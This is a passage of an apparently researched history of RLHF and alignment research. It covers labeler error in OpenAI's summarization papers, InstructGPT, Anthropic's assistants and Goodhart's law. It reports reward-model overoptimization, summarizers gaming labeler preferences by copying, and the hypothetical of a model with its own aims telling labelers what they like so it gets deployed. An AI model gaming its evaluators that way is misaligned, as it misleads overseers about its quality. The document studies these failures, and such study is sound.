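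By 2022 OpenAI's researchers were citing forum posts. Saunders and colleagues cite two that report on debate experiments with human debaters, a line of work whose results they call generally mixed. They also cite a post by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu about getting a model to reveal what it knows. They cite it for the possibility that a model cannot put a problem into words, which may be a core difficulty of alignment. Some forum posts also became papers themselves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which covers both amplification and debate, began as an Alignment Forum post.

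### What the papers left behind

According to the amplification paper, X will approximate "an exponentially large team of copies of H" if training goes well. This is very close to HCH, but the paper does not use that name or suggest that the team's answers represent H's enlightened judgment. An appendix about choosing between two transit system designs says that when there is no external measure of quality, researchers can define the task by how a person breaks down the problem. This keeps a little of the essays' original aim, which was to define a person's considered values in the same way.

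Wu and colleagues use a more modest standard, good summaries "as judged by humans", which does not allow for the judges being wrong. Irving and Askell are a partial exception, because they discuss aligned answers in terms of reflective equilibrium, roughly the views people would settle on after thinking them through.

The loss came partly from a change in Christiano's own aims, and not only from writing for machine learning researchers. In the October 2016 essay he had already argued that an agent with little understanding of human values could be acceptable if it remained under human control, and that it could help people realize their values once it had learned more about them. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the goal as powerful assistants that only try to help their operators. In 2021 he defined alignment on AXRP as an AI trying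 to do what you want it to do. A system could meet that standard before anyone had defined enlightened judgment.

A second omission is harder to explain this way. In a November 2018 forum comment, Christiano listed three conditions that amplification must meet to produce an aligned system: combining copies of the model with a person must preserve alignment, training a new model on the result must also preserve it, and the combined system must be smart enough to supervise the new model. The paper's discussion section defends only the claim that several copies can outperform one.

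Forum readers had doubts about the other two conditions. One critic argued that people could each carry out a small step of an algorithm they did not understand, without knowing whether the whole was doing good or harm. A commenter on the reprint of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making the training step safe was the hardest part of the approach. The paper mentions neither objection, and its experiments could not have tested them, because questions about shuffles and shortest paths have correct answers and involve no human values.

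Work on debate continues. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the 2018 paper's assumption that an honest debater can simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how debate training might support the claim that an AI agent will not sabotage its company's research. One premise is that a system that does well in debates is mostly honest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites the 2018 paper and a 2020 Alignment Forum write-up, but none of the original essays. Judges' mistakes remain a concern and are the subject of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

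## Labeler error in the language model papers of 2019 and 2020

OpenAI researchers encountered human error in their own data when they applied RLHF to language models. In 2019 their labelers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, and the models learned to copy. For a second paper, in 2020, OpenAI trained and monitored its labelers until they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. This dealt with mistakes that the researchers could recognize. Christiano's argument about human error also covers mistakes that researchers and labelers share, which agreement between them cannot reveal. He co-wrote both papers and led the team behind the second, but neither cites his essay or any other forum writing.

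### Choosing the best of four texts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues moved reward modeling from games and simulated robots to language. Their reasons were that people often express complex information about values in words, and that schemes such as amplification and debate require machines and people to talk to each other.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) describes training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, cheerfully in one task and with vivid physical description in the other. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* or Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

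Labelers from the company Scale AI read each passage and chose the best of four candidate texts. Offering four options instead of two makes better use of the time a labeler spends reading the passage. In an earlier version, labelers gave scores from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

The reward model gives each text a score, r. It predicts that a labeler will choose text A with probability

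P(A) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B) + exp r(C) + exp r(D)).

If text A scores 2 and the other three texts score 0, the predicted probability that the labeler chooses A is 71%. The training penalty, calculated as in the 2017 preference-learning paper, is 0.34 if the labeler chooses A and 2.34 if the labeler chooses any other text. With only two texts, the probability formula is the same as that paper's Bradley-Terry model.

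The 2017 paper's assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time no longer appears. Ziegler and colleagues mention models of human error only in their survey of earlier work, where they cite a 2017 translation paper that used several such models to imitate human raters.

### The KL penalty

As with Pong, a policy that chases a reward model's score can soon produce output for which the score is unreliable. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

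R = r − β log(π / ρ).

Here π is the probability the trained policy gives to a text, ρ is the probability the starting model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a text 20 times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the text loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over everything the policy writes is the KL divergence between the two models.

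The penalty also encourages variety. In the style tasks, the labelers judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a test with an automatic score for cheerfulness, a policy trained without the penalty wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

But the penalty limits the effect of sound and mistaken preferences alike. For a given β, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each text by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose labelers overrate copied summaries by 0.3 points. This error alone makes the odds of a copied summary 20 times higher with β at 0.1, the value for news articles, and about 22,000 times higher with β at 0.03, the value for Reddit posts. Real policies stop short of this optimum, so the actual effect would be smaller, but a weaker penalty gives labeling errors more influence.

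In one training run, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but because the penalty was reversed too, the prose stayed natural. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The labelers' mistake in judging summaries was harder to notice than this failure, which anyone reading the output could have seen.

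### The summarizers that copied

On the style tasks, labelers preferred text from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the starting model's text 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% of the time for description. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons, with new ones collected throughout training, and produced more unusual results.

| Result for the 60,000-label summarizer | Reddit posts | News articles |
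|---|---|---|
| How often it copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labelers preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labelers preferred it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Summaries the researchers judged accurate | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Labelers liked the model's summaries far better than those people had written, and liked the first three sentences of the source better still.

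One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. A model trained to imitate the human-written summaries paraphrased more, but only 8 of 30 Reddit summaries and 19 of 30 news summaries from it were accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so those who chose copied sentences over invented facts were following them.

This does not explain why the labelers also rejected the human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, is blunter about this than the paper. The researchers found those summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought labelers wanted to work quickly and had adopted the shortcut of selecting whatever copied from the source text. Ziegler and colleagues described a "mismatch" between what the labelers judged and the kind of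 quality the researchers hoped to teach. This is the same sort of error as overrating a robot's smooth movement, so more labels would only have confirmed it.

The paper also reports agreement rates, and although its two versions of them conflict, both show that labelers and researchers judged rather differently. According to the main text, the researchers agreed with labelers on 38% of four-way choices for sentiment and 46% for Reddit summaries. In the appendix, those are the rates at which labelers agreed with one another, and the researchers agreed with labelers 44% and 38% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other on 62% and 61%, and guessing would give 25%.

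These rates come from the starting model's writing, so they do not measure how well labelers judged the copied summaries. Scale AI checked labelers' work by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. These questions also came from the starting model's writing, so they became distinguishable from the real ones as the policy changed.

### Training labelers to judge as researchers do

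In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they could not compare enough summaries themselves.

OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so they had nothing to gain by rushing. The contractors first did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers kept comparing the contractors' answers with each other and with their own, discussed hard cases in a chat room and on video calls, and fired the weakest performers. They also collected labels in large batches instead of continuously,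 which left time to check them.

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of a set of two-way comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The margins of error overlap, so labelers were not necessarily the more reliable group. Across all the data used to train the reward model, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

Guessing gives 50% agreement on two-way choices and 25% on four-way choices, so a fairer measure is the share of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement that people covered. For Reddit summaries, agreement between researchers and labelers covered 17% of that distance in 2019, by the appendix's figures, and 54% in 2020. Agreement among researchers covered 48% in 2019 and 46% in 2020. The texts compared were different in the two years, but the gap between labelers and researchers had evidently closed.

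The summaries improved too. Labelers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. For the best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. That model also copied no more from the source than an imitation-trained model of the same size, with 46% of its text matching the source by one measure of word-pair overlap, compared with 49%.

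A milder version of the old problem remained. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post about the paper, reports that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models converged on the longest length allowed. Correcting for length reduced the best model's preference rate from 70% to 65%. The reward model favored length more than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63% to 66% of the time, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Whether the labelers' preference for longer summaries was a mistake depends on what the summary is for.

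### Where more optimization made summaries worse

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far they could optimize policies against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier reward model with penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the human-written ones.

Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The final models had KL divergences of 18 and 14 from their starting models. At a KL divergence of about 250, the model summarized a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as a misspelled complaint that he kept putting it off, ending in an abusive plea for help. Nearly all the summaries sampled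 at that setting ended in much the same words, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

The curve shows where the reward model's scores diverge from the labelers' judgments. Because those judgments are the standard, the curve cannot show where the labelers are wrong. If they all overrate some feature, a policy that produces more of it will score better with both the reward model and the labelers. By that standard, the copying summarizer of 2019 was very successful, since labelers chose it over the human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about this problem, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labelers who had trained it.

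### What the two papers cited

| Type of reference | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 29 | 39 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 16 | 21 |
| Journal articles | 0 | 6 |
| Books, reports and code | 3 | 4 |
| No venue given | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 73 |
| Forum posts, blog essays on alignment, or reports from alignment organizations | 0 | 0 |

The word "forum" appears in the 2020 list only because of *SIGIR Forum*, a journal about information retrieval.

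Both papers cite published work in place of the forum arguments. The 2019 paper cites the amplification paper, the debate paper and DeepMind's agenda as sources of ways to help people supervise machines. The 2020 paper cites the amplification paper for the same purpose and the agenda for reward learning, but does not cite the debate paper. It also cites a 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan for kinds of feedback other than comparisons. A reader of either paper could follow the agenda to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behavior does not determine preferences, but neither paper indicates that the proof is relevant.

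The 2019 paper restates part of Christiano's argument without citing a source. It says that fitting a model to human evaluations does not show that those evaluations "capture what we really care about". It also expresses doubt that averaging more labels would solve every difficulty with ambiguous tasks, and suggests asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. These remarks cover labelers who take shortcuts or weigh several flaws differently, but not errors that the researchers might share with them.

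The 2020 paper comes closer when it says that on tasks people cannot easily evaluate, it is particularly hard to tell whether a system is aligned with its designer's intentions. It cites the amplification paper for a possible remedy. OpenAI's post acknowledges that the method does not determine how a model should behave, which is a separate question. Where people might disagree about that, both the paper and the post recommend involving affected groups instead of treating researchers' labels as the gold standard. Involving those groups would help with conflicts over values but would not correct a mistake that everyone makes.

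The NeurIPS reviewers of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) did not raise the forum arguments about labeler error. Their four reviews are mostly about novelty, baselines and presentation. One reviewer found the comparison of agreement rates useful, and another thought a close relationship with labelers could not count as a good contribution.

A forum post, also called *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, contains a draft entry for the *Alignment Newsletter*. According to the draft, the paper's lessons are that data quality becomes very important and that even very large models do not allow unlimited optimization of the reward. One commenter objected that the same labelers had apparently provided the training preferences and judged the final models.

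### Errors that researchers share

OpenAI selected its labelers partly by their agreement with the researchers, which can favor a labeler who shares the researchers' biases over a more accurate one. If researchers misjudged 20 of 100 pairs of summaries because a confident tone impressed them, a labeler with the same weakness and no other errors would agree with them on all 100 pairs. A labeler who always picked the better summary would agree on only 80.

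Agreement among the researchers does not show that they were right either. If two people each pick the better summary 84% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's researchers did. They will also agree 73% of the time if each is right only 16% of the time. The second possibility can be dismissed only by assuming that researchers are usually right, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Stiennon and colleagues report that agreement rose to about 95% when researchers discussed the comparisons. Discussion probably corrected some oversights, but it can also lead people to agree on a wrong answer.

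The researchers have a good reply for summaries. Christiano allowed that a simple model of error is good enough in a narrow domain, and judging a two-sentence summary of a Reddit post is a narrow task. Anyone who doubts a summary can read the post. The failure of 2019 was a gap between labelers and researchers, and closing it produced better summaries.

The researchers also corrected for at least one labeler bias that they would have had too. Someone who has just read a post may not notice that its summary is ambiguous, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. Labelers therefore wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post. Like the white lines added for the grasping robot, this reduces a bias without modeling it.

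In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers disagreed with them. Labelers had the same preference in 2020, and this time the researchers, six of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, examined a sample of 143 judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the human-written summary on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

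Some of what had looked like labeler error in 2019 may have been the researchers' error. The evidence is limited, because the labelers and instructions had changed and most of the opening sentences' advantage came from their length. But the researchers learned something from the surprising ratings that they would have missed if they had simply trained the labelers to prefer the human-written summaries.

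Forum writers could reply that their arguments were about harder tasks than summarization. Stiennon and colleagues say that longer-term concerns partly motivated their work, and they expect more powerful systems to make subtler and more safety-critical mistakes. Reading the source may not be enough to catch such mistakes, and researchers may be no better at spotting them than the labelers they hire. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to make human behavior fairly predictable, and said he cared about the problems that would remain after that. By 2020 the largest reward models were approaching a single person's accuracy at predicting labelers' choices, so summarization was close to that stage.

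A better check on shared errors is to build comparisons whose right answer is known in advance. Stiennon and colleagues did this by swapping the roles of the people in a summary, and their larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It preferred a post's title to the same title repeated twice only 58% of the time. Such tests do not require anyone to judge each pair, but they cover only the flaws that researchers think to introduce.

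## InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants, 2021 to 2022

Between December 2021 and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published three papers about training language models to help with almost any written request. People judging the models' answers often have nothing to check them against, whereas a summary can be checked against the original post. The researchers were unusually open about whose judgments their models had learned from, and they explicitly left larger questions about human values to others. They made little use of forum writers' arguments about those questions. Of the roughly 200 references in the three papers, one is a forum post and none is an essay from a researcher's own blog.

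### Three ways to train an assistant

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, had co-written most of the earlier RLHF papers. The company's first paper on assistants, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), began with a simple method, giving language models a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the models' behavior on the researchers' tests, and the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, lost little of their ability on other tasks.

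Anthropic also compared reward models, which it calls preference models, with models trained only to imitate good examples. The reward models were much better at ranking answers whose quality is a matter of degree, such as summaries. They had little advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or fails.

OpenAI's InstructGPT came next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, most of them from OpenAI's customers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, far more than asking about one pair at a time. Finally, the researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons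 and trained the model to score well on it, with a KL penalty.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

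A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's own use of RLHF. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply when asking for help, and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behavior. In the second case, training then favored the less harmful reply. In the last phase, the researchers retrained the models about once a week on new conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers thought many of the writers' questions were too easy.

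All three papers became standard references. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used them and the 2017 preference-learning paper as starting points for a study of 94 alignment papers.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". They explain who shaped the result. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled difficult cases in a chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and a customer might want an app to hold people's attention for as long as possible when its users might not. OpenAI had admitted these customers from a waiting list that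 began with its own employees, which tilted the group toward people in the employees' networks.

The researchers do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They think no system can suit everyone's preferences at once, and suggest building models that different groups could adapt to their own values.

DeepMind's 2018 agenda had set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow, so this discussion was progress. But it did not address Christiano's argument about human error, because even a perfectly representative group of labelers could still be fooled by the same confident answer.

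Ouyang and colleagues come closer to that argument when they discuss a 2020 article by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system might be aligned with, including instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and ideal preferences. People's choices show their revealed preferences, while their ideal preferences are roughly those they would have if they were well informed and reasoned well, so the two differ when people make mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues say they used the user's inferred intention "for simplicity" and that the subject needs more research. They therefore knew they were setting aside a harder problem, though they cite a philosophy journal for it and not the forums.

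InstructGPT's training data also show why it is risky to treat labels as evidence of what people value. During training, the researchers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, they asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were the researchers' real concerns. Anyone who took the training labels at face value would conclude that the labelers cared little about harm, when they were being paid to apply OpenAI's priorities. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the instructions were part of the planner, the process that turns what people want into what they do. The researchers could allow for the instructions because they knew what they were, but could not allow in the same way for biases that nobody had written down.

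As a result of this choice, the model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, which the researchers described as perhaps its greatest limitation.

### Why Anthropic chose helpful, honest and harmless

Askell and colleagues define an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They chose these criteria because they are simple and memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned system. The criteria are also broad, so testers can challenge an assistant in many ways.

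In the introduction, the researchers are impatient with earlier debates. They remark that people have written a great deal trying to define alignment and guess how it might go wrong, but cite none of it. In their view, most alignment research covered specialized systems or small parts of the problem, or was rather speculative. Now that capable language models existed, they thought researchers needed a good excuse for not working on the problem directly.

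An appendix defines alignment more carefully, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. A helpful assistant tries to do what is in people's best interests, a harmless one tries to avoid harming them, and an honest one tries to inform them and not deceive them. An assistant that always did all three would very probably be highly aligned with the people it served. The researchers acknowledge that the criteria overlap, since failing to help someone can count as harming them, but they keep all three because each draws attention to a different kind of failure.

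The criteria can also conflict when more than one person is involved. If a user wants help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant cannot help without harming those people. Refusing makes the assistant less aligned with the user.

The appendix then lists the questions this definition leaves open: whose rankings count, how to combine them, and whether the relevant rankings are people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or something ethical. Askell and colleagues refer readers to Gabriel's article and hope that progress will not require certainty about any of these questions. But they want to make the questions explicit, because training a system may implicitly favor some answers over others.

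Of the three papers, the one by Askell and colleagues acknowledges most clearly that ambitious value learning is a separate problem. They choose not to take it on. They share the concern that aligning extremely capable systems may be qualitatively different from aligning current ones, but they think the best preparation is to align current systems first and then study how the methods scale. If those efforts kept failing, researchers would at least learn which problems were hardest and would have a good argument for more caution about building larger models.

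That is a reasonable research strategy, and most requests to InstructGPT were modest. Writing text, answering open questions and brainstorming made up 69% of the prompts used for its reward model, and fewer than 1% of its test prompts asked for a moral judgment. But both companies' assistants accepted almost any request, so the researchers could not rely on the tasks staying narrow, as they could when training agents to play Atari games.

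The greater difficulty is that Anthropic's definition refers to people's best interests, but the reward model was trained to predict which of two replies a crowdworker would find more helpful. Someone might prefer a flattering reply that was bad for them. To infer people's best interests from these choices, researchers would need the model of human error that Christiano said nobody had.

Bai and colleagues went further in leaving the criteria to others, mostly letting crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They described themselves as largely agnostic about which values define acceptable behavior, and suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could collect preferences from a wider range of people.

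Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic also selected crowdworkers by how well they wrote, not by how often they agreed with the researchers. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's results. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking. Anthropic's method was less likely to pass on the researchers' own biases, but it gave the model whatever biases most of the crowd shared.

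### Mistakes that labelers missed or rewarded

All three teams found signs of human error in their data. When Askell and colleagues had contractors compare models of different sizes, the ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' limited instructions and incentive to finish quickly. They were probably right, but they could not have concluded this from the ratings alone. They relied on what they already believed about larger models, the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had proved necessary.

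InstructGPT often hedged. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers noticed the error because it was obvious that the pumpkin would most likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly to blame. They had told labelers to reward humility about what the model knew. Labelers may then have rewarded hedging in general, and the reward model would have learned to do the same. Collecting more labels under the same instructions would have reinforced the error.

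Some of the errors at Anthropic were harder to see. Researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that did not work. In one conversation, a user asked where the word "gaol" comes from, and the assistant's answer contained mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would have trouble noticing without a reference book.

From examples like this, Bai and colleagues conclude that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately". They add that the model's incentives may then no longer be aligned. This restates an important part of Christiano's argument and is more direct than anything in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers. Bai and colleagues give no source for it, although they thank Christiano for feedback on the draft.

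Their remedy is to rely less on human judgment where something better is available. Honesty seems a good candidate, because people can check many facts against other sources. The remedy would not work for Christiano's harder cases, such as whether a plan for a city is good, because there is no reference to check the answer against.

Two of the paper's checks on its reward models also have limits that Christiano's essay helps to explain. One check found that the reward models' scores accurately predicted crowdworkers' choices, at least for ordinary replies. Bai and colleagues reasonably infer that people similar to their crowdworkers will prefer replies with higher scores. But if crowdworkers preferred replies with impressive false links, a reward model that predicted this preference perfectly would still pass the check.

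For the other check, Bai and colleagues divided their data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant against one model and scored it with the other. If the two models' scores diverged, the assistant was probably exploiting errors specific to the first model. A bias common among the crowdworkers would appear in both halves of the data, so the scores could agree and both be wrong. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that both models might fail in the same way, so they do not treat the test as conclusive.

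### What the three papers cited

| Type of reference | Askell and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints, or no venue given | 40 | 66 | 58 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 3 | 18 | 5 |
| Journal and encyclopedia articles | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Books, reports, code, data and company web pages | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forum posts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Essays from researchers' own blogs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
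| Total | 48 | 90 | 63 |

The one forum post cited is the report on eliciting latent knowledge that Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published on the Alignment Forum in December 2021. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow some instructions in languages other than English and about code, despite few training examples of either. They cite the report as recent research on how well such generalization scales as models become more capable.

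The report is more relevant to InstructGPT than this citation suggests. Its main subject is the risk that a model trained on people's judgments will learn to report what those people would believe, even when the model has better information. This is a problem of labeler error, but Ouyang and colleagues do not mention it when they discuss the limits of their labelers. Christiano co-authored both works.

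None of the three papers cites Christiano's essays, the 2018 essay series, or Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. Two of them cite the amplification and debate papers, as well as *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI systems that let people correct them. Ouyang and colleagues cite *Corrigibility* as an example of theoretical work in a field they call historically rather abstract. The third paper, by Bai and colleagues, cites none of these works, nor the 2017 preference-learning paper, but it does cite OpenAI's later summarization papers.

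Bai and colleagues cite no forum writing on learned optimization, the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own. The closest work they cite is *Objective robustness in deep reinforcement learning*, a 2021 paper by Jack Koch and others, which they mention in a single sentence to support the point that a trained policy could fail in dangerous ways in unfamiliar situations. They also worry that their methods might make models aligned only "on the surface", which is close to the forum concern, but they cite no one on this point, and the most specific harm they mention is hidden bias.

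### How "alignment", "intent" and "alignment tax" changed

These papers adopted some of the forums' vocabulary more readily than the forums' arguments. In 2018, Christiano defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. Askell and colleagues similarly define alignment by what the system is trying to do, explaining in a footnote that an agent can be fully aligned with someone and still misunderstand what that person wants.

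In April 2022, Bai and colleagues described aligned behavior as "just another capability" that large models can learn. In a footnote, they still insisted that an aligned assistant must be thoroughly helpful, honest and harmless, beyond behaving well in a few settings. But their tests measured only what the models did, and could not distinguish such an assistant from one that had learned to please its judges.

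The companies also used "human values" differently. OpenAI's researchers said that they were not aligning InstructGPT with any broad notion of human values, while Anthropic's first paper described an assistant "aligned with human values, meaning that it is helpful, honest, and harmless". In a heading in its second paper, Anthropic claimed that alignment with human values essentially does not reduce performance. Anthropic's wording was stronger, but the methods were similar, since both companies trained on the choices of a small group of paid workers.

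Ouyang and colleagues credit DeepMind's agenda for their use of "intent", but in that agenda the user also gives the feedback. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a stranger meant from the prompt alone, so the model was aligned with their interpretation of the user's intent. Suppose a user asks for a simple explanation of a drug's side effects and means one without jargon, but most labelers think she wants a short one. The reward model will then learn to prefer brevity. The researchers acknowledge that a labeler's guess may differ from what the user intended, and labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts.

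All three papers use the term "alignment tax", meaning the extra cost or loss of ability that comes with making a system aligned, without citing a source. The idea was older. Christiano had asked for alignment methods to be competitive in 2017, and DeepMind had asked in its agenda for them to be economical. Ouyang and colleagues similarly argue that the tax matters because people may not adopt a safer system if it is less capable.

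The papers measured the alignment tax mainly as a change in benchmark scores. RLHF initially made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on predicting ordinary text. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used for GPT-3. At Anthropic, RLHF made small models less capable but often improved those with 13 billion parameters or more, and Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses".

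These results matter because developers might well not have used a method with a high alignment tax. But Christiano had also asked for methods that would work even under the worst conditions, and Bai and colleagues say they studied only average behavior. The low tax RLHF imposed on the models of 2022 does not show how high the tax would be for a system whose mistakes people cannot detect.

Askell and colleagues did credit forum writers for one idea. They considered adding "handleable" as a fourth criterion, meaning that an assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intend. They compared this to corrigibility and cited the 2015 paper. They thought it a good candidate because failures to behave this way may deserve special attention, but they left it out of the definition.

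### From preferences to written principles

In December 2022 Anthropic stopped relying on crowdworkers to judge harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that starts with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English, and the model criticized and revised its own answers to follow them. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced the human labels for harmlessness.

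Value learning had been an alternative to writing an objective by hand, and here researchers partly returned to a written one, though they still used human comparisons for helpfulness. People can read a principle and object to it, which they could not easily do with the 44,000 comparisons of harmful replies that crowdworkers had made for the earlier assistant. The method also keeps crowdworkers' misjudgments of harm out of the new labels. But a principle may be mistaken, and a model may misapply a good one, so researchers still need a way to recognize wrong judgments.

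## Goodhart's law, from a forum taxonomy to measured curves

In October 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an RLHF study measuring how far a policy can be optimized for a reward model's score before its answers get worse. They used another model in place of human labelers, so their curves don't reflect labeling mistakes by humans. They interpreted the results using a classification from LessWrong concerning Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and cited the classification's later preprint version.

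### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of the law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted on LessWrong on 30 December 2017, that the name covers at least four mechanisms. In each, somebody has a goal but selects or acts on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. In RLHF, the reward model's score is a proxy for how good an answer is.

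| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus noise, so a high value is partly luck | The answer with the highest score out of 1,000 is usually good, but its score is too high |
| Extremal | Extreme values occur in situations unlike those where the proxy tracked the goal | Longer answers were better in the training comparisons, so the policy writes answers far longer than any of them |
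| Causal | The proxy and the goal went together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model favors length and the policy pads its answers |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal takes advantage of the proxy | A model with aims of its own gives labelers the answers they like so that they will deploy it |

Both examples about length are based on Gao and colleagues' paper. Garrabrant had written that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal variant.

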